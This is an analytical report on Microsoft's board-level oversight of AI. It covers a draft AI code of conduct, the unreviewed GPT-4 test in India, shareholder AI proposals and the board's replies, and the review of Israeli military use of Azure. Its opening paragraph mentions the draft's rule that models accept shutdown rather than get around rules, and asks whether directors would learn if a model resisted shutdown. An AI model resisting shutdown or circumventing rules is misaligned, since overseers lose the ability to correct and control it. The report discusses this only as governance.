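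In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the behavior of its own models. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. None of the reported provisions assigns any decision to the board. The shutdown rule leaves open who at Microsoft can order a shutdown and whether the directors would be told if a model resisted.

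Microsoft's directors formally approve some reports. The board approved the company's statement on forced labor in its supply chain at its meeting on December 2, 2025, and Penny Pritzker signed it as a director and chair of the public policy committee (Microsoft, 2025). Australian law requires that kind of approval. No comparable requirement applies to the AI transparency reports, and executives rather than directors signed the forewords in 2024 and 2025.

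### The India test

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint panel, called the Deployment Safety Board, to review powerful models before release. It was not a board of directors. In its response to the UK government for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said that the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release, and that they had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

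Microsoft had already tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in late 2022, without the panel's approval. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes a New Yorker investigation based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Microsoft went ahead with the test although OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored."

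Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam Online. The claim that OpenAI advised against the tests is less certain because it relies on the New Yorker's reporting.

The breach happened at the bottom of the reporting line, where a product team gave users access to a model before the required review. It isn't public whether the Office of Responsible AI, Smith or Scott knew in advance. The only director at either organization known to have heard about it was Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's nonprofit board, who found out informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Hoffman was then a director of both organizations and could have told Microsoft's board, but there is no evidence that he knew.

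Nothing public shows that the matter reached Microsoft's directors. They had good reason to want to know, because a Microsoft team had bypassed the safety process that the company shared with OpenAI. This was relevant both to how well Microsoft controlled its own staff and to the partnership. In January 2023, within a few months of the test, Smith sent the directors his memo on the $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

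Shaw's denial is weak further evidence that the board wasn't briefed, since a company that had investigated the breach and told its directors would be less likely to deny it to a newspaper. But the directors may have had a confidential briefing that the press office didn't know about. Under the 2025 framework, an executive would still decide whether to tell the board about a similar breach.

### Whether the reports are enough

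Critics complain that Microsoft publishes its procedures but not the results. ConductAtlas' *Microsoft · Responsible AI* objects that Microsoft's internal AI bodies are not accountable to anyone outside the company and that nobody independent audits their decisions. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) says that Microsoft's summary of its review of Israeli military use of its cloud leaves out the method, the specific findings and any mention of internal accountability.

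Microsoft says it publishes annual reports and that the public policy committee receives regular updates and gives feedback on them. Its internal auditors also send an assessment to the Audit Committee every quarter. They are Microsoft employees, but they don't work for the product teams. There are decent reasons to keep board discussions private. Directors ask blunter questions when they don't expect to read them in a lawsuit, and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers.

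Those reasons justify keeping the minutes secret, but not saying so little about whether the system works. In 2023 Microsoft could accurately describe a review process and name GPT-4 as a model that had gone through it, without disclosing that one of its teams had skipped the review. Journalists and former OpenAI staff revealed that. A description of a procedure is poor evidence that people follow it, and even poorer evidence that directors find out when someone doesn't.

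Microsoft could tell shareholders more without publishing anything a director said. It could report how many meetings of the public policy committee included discussion of AI, how many releases executives delayed or refused on safety grounds, and whether management told the committee about every serious incident. It already commits to a minimum number of cybersecurity reviews a year, and its forced-labor statement includes the date the board approved it.

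## Shareholder proposals on AI risk and the board's replies

Shareholders who want Microsoft to disclose more about AI can put a request on the ballot at the annual meeting. The board opposed every AI proposal from 2023 to 2025, and shareholders voted all of them down. The votes are advisory, so the directors could have declined to act even if a proposal had passed.

### How a proposal reaches the ballot

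Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires companies to print qualifying shareholder proposals in their proxy statements. A shareholder can file a proposal after owning at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. Each shareholder can submit one proposal per meeting, of up to 500 words. The board prints its voting recommendation and a reply of any length alongside the proposal.

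A company can try to keep a proposal off the ballot, for example because the filer missed the deadline or the request concerns ordinary business. Companies have traditionally first asked the SEC's staff whether the staff would object to leaving the proposal out. Microsoft left out two proposals in 2025. In one case the staff agreed that the filer, Chris Mueller, had not met the ownership rules.

The other came from John Chevedden, an investor who files proposals at many companies. It asked for an independent chair, according to the proxy-voting firm Manifest. In August, Microsoft asked SEC staff to agree that he had filed late, but the federal government shut down on October 1 before they answered. Microsoft withdrew its request on October 21 and excluded the proposal anyway, saying Chevedden had no verifiable record of filing on time. Manifest criticized this as a break with longstanding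 best practice. Microsoft may well have been right about the date, but nobody outside the company ruled on it, even though the proposal concerned the board's own independence.

If the latest vote on a proposal won too little support, the company can also exclude similar proposals for about three years. The minimum is 5% if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15% if they have voted twice, and 25% if they have voted three or more times.

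In November 2025, SEC staff said they would stop answering most companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals until the end of September 2026, a period that included the months when Microsoft was preparing its 2026 ballot. The SEC then proposed repealing Rule 14a-8. Without the rule, access to the ballot would depend on state law and each company's bylaws, and a small shareholder might have to pay to send a proposal to other investors.

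The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), the conservative group that campaigned against Reid Hoffman, filed a proposal asking Microsoft to keep its shareholder proposal process regardless of what the SEC did. Microsoft settled with the group, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026), and agreed to preserve proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

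### How Microsoft counts the votes

Microsoft divides the votes for a proposal by the votes for and against. It leaves out abstentions, along with shares whose owners gave their brokers no instructions. Microsoft counted 1,336,945,255 votes for the 2025 proposal on human rights due diligence and 3,738,252,211 against:

1,336,945,255 ÷ (1,336,945,255 + 3,738,252,211) = 26.34%

Including the 108 million abstentions would have lowered the figure to 25.8%. Supporters held about 18% of all Microsoft shares.

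### AI proposals since 2023

The table covers proposals about how Microsoft builds AI or what customers do with it. One filer is missing because the listing in PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation* doesn't give a name. (PRI, the Principles for Responsible Investment, is an investor network with a database of shareholder proposals.)

| Year | Filer | Request | Result |
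|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Arjuna Capital | Report on misinformation from generative AI | Failed, about 21% |
| 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Report on misinformation from generative AI | Failed |
| 2024 | NLPC | Report on how Microsoft obtains training data | Failed, about 36% |
| 2024 | As You Sow | Report on AI for oil and gas production | Failed |
| 2025 | NLPC | Report on the risks of misusing training data | Failed, 13.36% |
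| 2025 | As You Sow and others | Report on AI for oil and gas production | Failed, 8.75% |
| 2025 | Not named by PRI | Report on religious and political bias in generative AI | Failed, 0.69% |
| 2025 | Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary and others | Report on whether human rights checks prevent misuse of AI and cloud services | Failed, 26.34% |
| 2026 | Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary and others | Report on whether human rights checks prevent misuse of AI and cloud services | Vote on December 8 |

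The board usually replies that Microsoft already publishes what the filers want. Microsoft opposed the 2025 proposal on bias, described in the proposal's title as censorship, by citing its AI transparency report, two other regular reports and outside assessments of its record on free expression.

The board answered the oil and gas proposal differently. As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy group, cited an estimate that two of Microsoft's contracts with the industry caused more emissions than Microsoft's total reported footprint. The board didn't dispute the estimate. It replied that accounting standards don't require companies to report emissions that their products make possible, and that the same tools also improve safety and reduce energy use. As You Sow wanted the figures because the standards leave them out.

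A related proposal asked for a report on cloud data centers in countries with poor human rights records, such as Saudi Arabia. It won 27.48% of the vote, more than any of that year's proposals in the table.

### The case for and against a training data report

NLPC argued that Microsoft could lose money in lawsuits and drive away customers if it used data carelessly. The New York Times and others had sued Microsoft and OpenAI for copyright infringement, and another lawsuit accused OpenAI of scraping private conversations and medical data from the web. NLPC also mentioned Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots of what users do, which Microsoft delayed after a public backlash. The group wanted an annual report on the risks, what Microsoft does about them and how it measures whether that works. NLPC said Microsoft published no such measure.

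The board called the report unnecessary. Microsoft said it doesn't train on pages behind paywalls or on sites that opt out, and that it trains on data from some consumer services but not from business customers. It publishes fact sheets about its models. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and Microsoft expected a California law to require similar reporting from January 2026. The company argued that more detail could expose trade secrets.

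The board had a good answer to part of the request, since the new laws require much of the basic disclosure. But shareholders can't tell from a summary of a model's training data how much legal risk Microsoft carries or whether its safeguards work. The board was least convincing on OpenAI, which it described as a separate organization that manages its own data. It referred shareholders to an OpenAI blog post. Microsoft sells products built on OpenAI's models and is a defendant in the Times lawsuit, so it bears some of the risk from OpenAI's data practices.

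The report might still have disappointed the shareholders who voted for it. A frank public estimate of copyright risk would help the plaintiffs, and NLPC's wording let Microsoft omit legally privileged material, which probably includes most of its lawyers' views on the cases.

Support for the proposal fell from about 36% to 13.36% in a year. Microsoft said that during the 2025 fiscal year it had approached investors holding over 35% of its shares to discuss training data, and the EU requirement took effect before the second vote. Either could have persuaded investors that they no longer needed the report. The result was below the 15% needed to resubmit a proposal after two votes, so Microsoft can probably exclude a similar one for the next few years.

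### Israeli military use of Azure

The human rights proposal grew out of reports in early 2025 that the Israeli military was using Azure and Microsoft's AI services in the war in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the reports internally, then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a further review. In May 2025 the company said it had "found no evidence to date" that Israel had used the technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers.

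Fifty-nine shareholders with more than $80 million in Microsoft stock filed the proposal on July 1, according to the campaign document *MICROSOFT HAS A DUE DILIGENCE PROBLEM*. The filers wanted to know whether Microsoft's human rights due diligence worked, meaning its checks on whether its business contributes to abuses and its response to any it finds. They also cited Chinese startups that had gone through a Microsoft support program and later worked with the police in Xinjiang.

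In August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Azure to store phone call data from mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft rehired Covington, this time with technical consultants. On September 25 it announced that some of the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage and AI services had broken Microsoft's terms of service. It disabled the subscriptions involved but continued to do business with the ministry.

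The two findings are technically consistent, because a customer can store intercepted calls without using them to choose targets. But Microsoft had looked into this customer for months and missed a serious violation until a newspaper described it. That was strong evidence for the filers, who had never claimed that Microsoft lacked procedures.

The board's reply in October 2025 mostly listed procedures, such as regular impact assessments, contract terms that ban abuse, and audits by the Global Network Initiative, a group that checks technology companies' records on free expression and privacy. Those audits are a useful outside check, but they cover a narrower subject than the proposal, which included violations of the laws of war.

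The board's better argument was about timing: a shareholder could reasonably vote no and wait, because Microsoft had already cut off the services and promised to publish the factual findings. It had also promised to publish the recommendations from Covington's ongoing, broader review of its human rights checks. A cloud company is also limited in what it can check, because businesses and governments wouldn't trust a provider that read their files whenever it had suspicions.

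GeekWire reported that Institutional Shareholder Services, a proxy adviser that tells big investors how to vote, supported the proposal, which it rarely does for a first filing. Glass Lewis, another proxy adviser, opposed it. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, said the proposal was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel. An older and broader request, listed in PRI's *Defense Customer Use of Microsoft Technology*, asked for an independent report on whether governments' use of Microsoft technology contributes to rights violations. It had won 20.43% of the vote.

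In June 2026 Microsoft published a summary of the second review. It confirmed The Guardian's claims about its cloud, according to the renewed proposal published by the Intercommunity Peace & Justice Center (IPJC, 2026). Microsoft also promised stricter human rights checks on its work with national security agencies, as *Microsoft verschärft Menschenrechtskontrollen nach Militär-Skandal* (2026) reported.

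The filers were not satisfied. Investor Advocates for Social Justice objected that the summary didn't say whether the military had used the surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza, offered nothing to the people harmed, and set no deadlines for its promised steps. The filers have a point about targeting, because Microsoft's first review had specifically addressed it. If Microsoft doesn't know the answer, it could have said so.

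The filers also complained about the treatment of employees, some of whom had raised the same risks since 2024. Microsoft fired four workers in 2025 after protests over Gaza, and they think this could discourage others from reporting abuses. Microsoft said the four had seriously broken company policy, and some of them had occupied Brad Smith's office. A company can punish a sit-in and still welcome complaints, though employees may not be sure of the difference. The reporting channel that Microsoft added in November 2025 accepts anonymous reports.

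### The ballot of December 8, 2026

The human rights proposal has returned as Proposal 5. The lead filer, a Catholic religious order, now has 55 co-filers. Together they hold more than $300 million in shares, nearly four times the 2025 amount but only about 0.01% of the company. The filers still use Israel as their main example, but they now also cite reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025.

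Microsoft has published its summary, so waiting for the review is no longer a reason to vote no. Shareholders can now judge whether the summary and the promised changes give them enough information about how well the checks work.

In Proposal 7, the New York State Common Retirement Fund, a public pension fund, asks for different people to serve as chair and chief executive because it says combining the jobs weakens oversight. According to Reed, the board recommends a vote against the proposal, arguing that Satya Nadella's knowledge of the business and its strategy makes him the director best qualified to lead.

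According to a similar proposal that Microsoft left off an earlier ballot, listed in PRI's *Independent Board Chairman at MICROSOFT CORPORATION*, a combined chair and chief executive can ignore a lead director's advice. That is overstated, because Sandra Peterson, the lead independent director, runs the yearly review of Nadella's performance, although Nadella is still the chair.

Microsoft has had both an independent chair and a chair who was also CEO. John Thompson was independent chair from 2014 to 2021, so he led the board when it approved the first OpenAI investment in 2019. Satya Nadella, the CEO, was also chair by the time of the $10 billion round in 2023. Nothing public shows that the directors questioned management harder under Thompson. But there is little evidence about either decision, so the history with OpenAI doesn't settle whether a separate chair would help.

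### Why the proposals lose

The biggest index fund managers, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, together hold roughly a fifth of Microsoft's shares, and they usually vote with management. In the year to June 2024, Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it voted on at US companies. BlackRock supported about 4% of such proposals worldwide.

These managers generally back a request for a report only if the company discloses too little about a risk that could affect its value. Microsoft publishes more about AI than most companies do, so it passes that test fairly easily. The managers also have small staffs voting at thousands of companies, which gives them reason to side with the board unless something is obviously wrong. Politics also affects their votes. Republican officials have attacked them for supporting environmental and social causes, and SEC guidance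 from February 2025 made it riskier for large passive investors to pressure management.

Low support for a proposal is therefore weak evidence that shareholders approve of how the board oversees AI. If all three index fund managers voted against the human rights proposal in 2025, about 37% of the remaining votes were in favor. But the index funds' votes don't fully explain the low support, since the proposal on AI bias won under 1% with the same shareholders voting.

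Most investors who wanted a human rights report didn't hold the directors responsible for its absence. Penny Pritzker, who chairs the committee that oversees responsible AI, won 99.47% of the vote at the same meeting. Only 27 million shares went against her, compared with 1.3 billion for the proposal.

### Whether Microsoft changed anything

The clearest evidence that failed proposals have an effect is the board's 2025 reply on data centers. The board said that Microsoft had "significantly enhanced" its explanations of its policies and practices each year the proposal had come back. It described a change in disclosure and didn't claim that the proposal had changed where Microsoft builds data centers.

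The misinformation proposal is a less convincing example of shareholder pressure leading to disclosure. Microsoft published its first AI transparency report five months after Arjuna Capital's proposal received about 21% of the vote, but it had promised the White House such reports before the vote. The law also required much of the company's later disclosure about training data.

Microsoft changed its Azure practices mostly before the vote. It disabled the Israeli subscriptions in September 2025. In a November message, it told employees about the new reporting channel and said it was strengthening its review of sensitive contracts before signing them. Microsoft filed the message with the SEC because it concerned the human rights proposal, so the company knew that shareholders might take it into account. In the message, however, Microsoft attributed the changes to the investigation that followed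 The Guardian's report. Microsoft announced stricter checks in June 2026, after the vote, but they followed a review that had begun before it.

NLPC got a firmer commitment from its proposal on shareholder rights. Microsoft settled before a vote, agreeing to preserve those rights through 2027.
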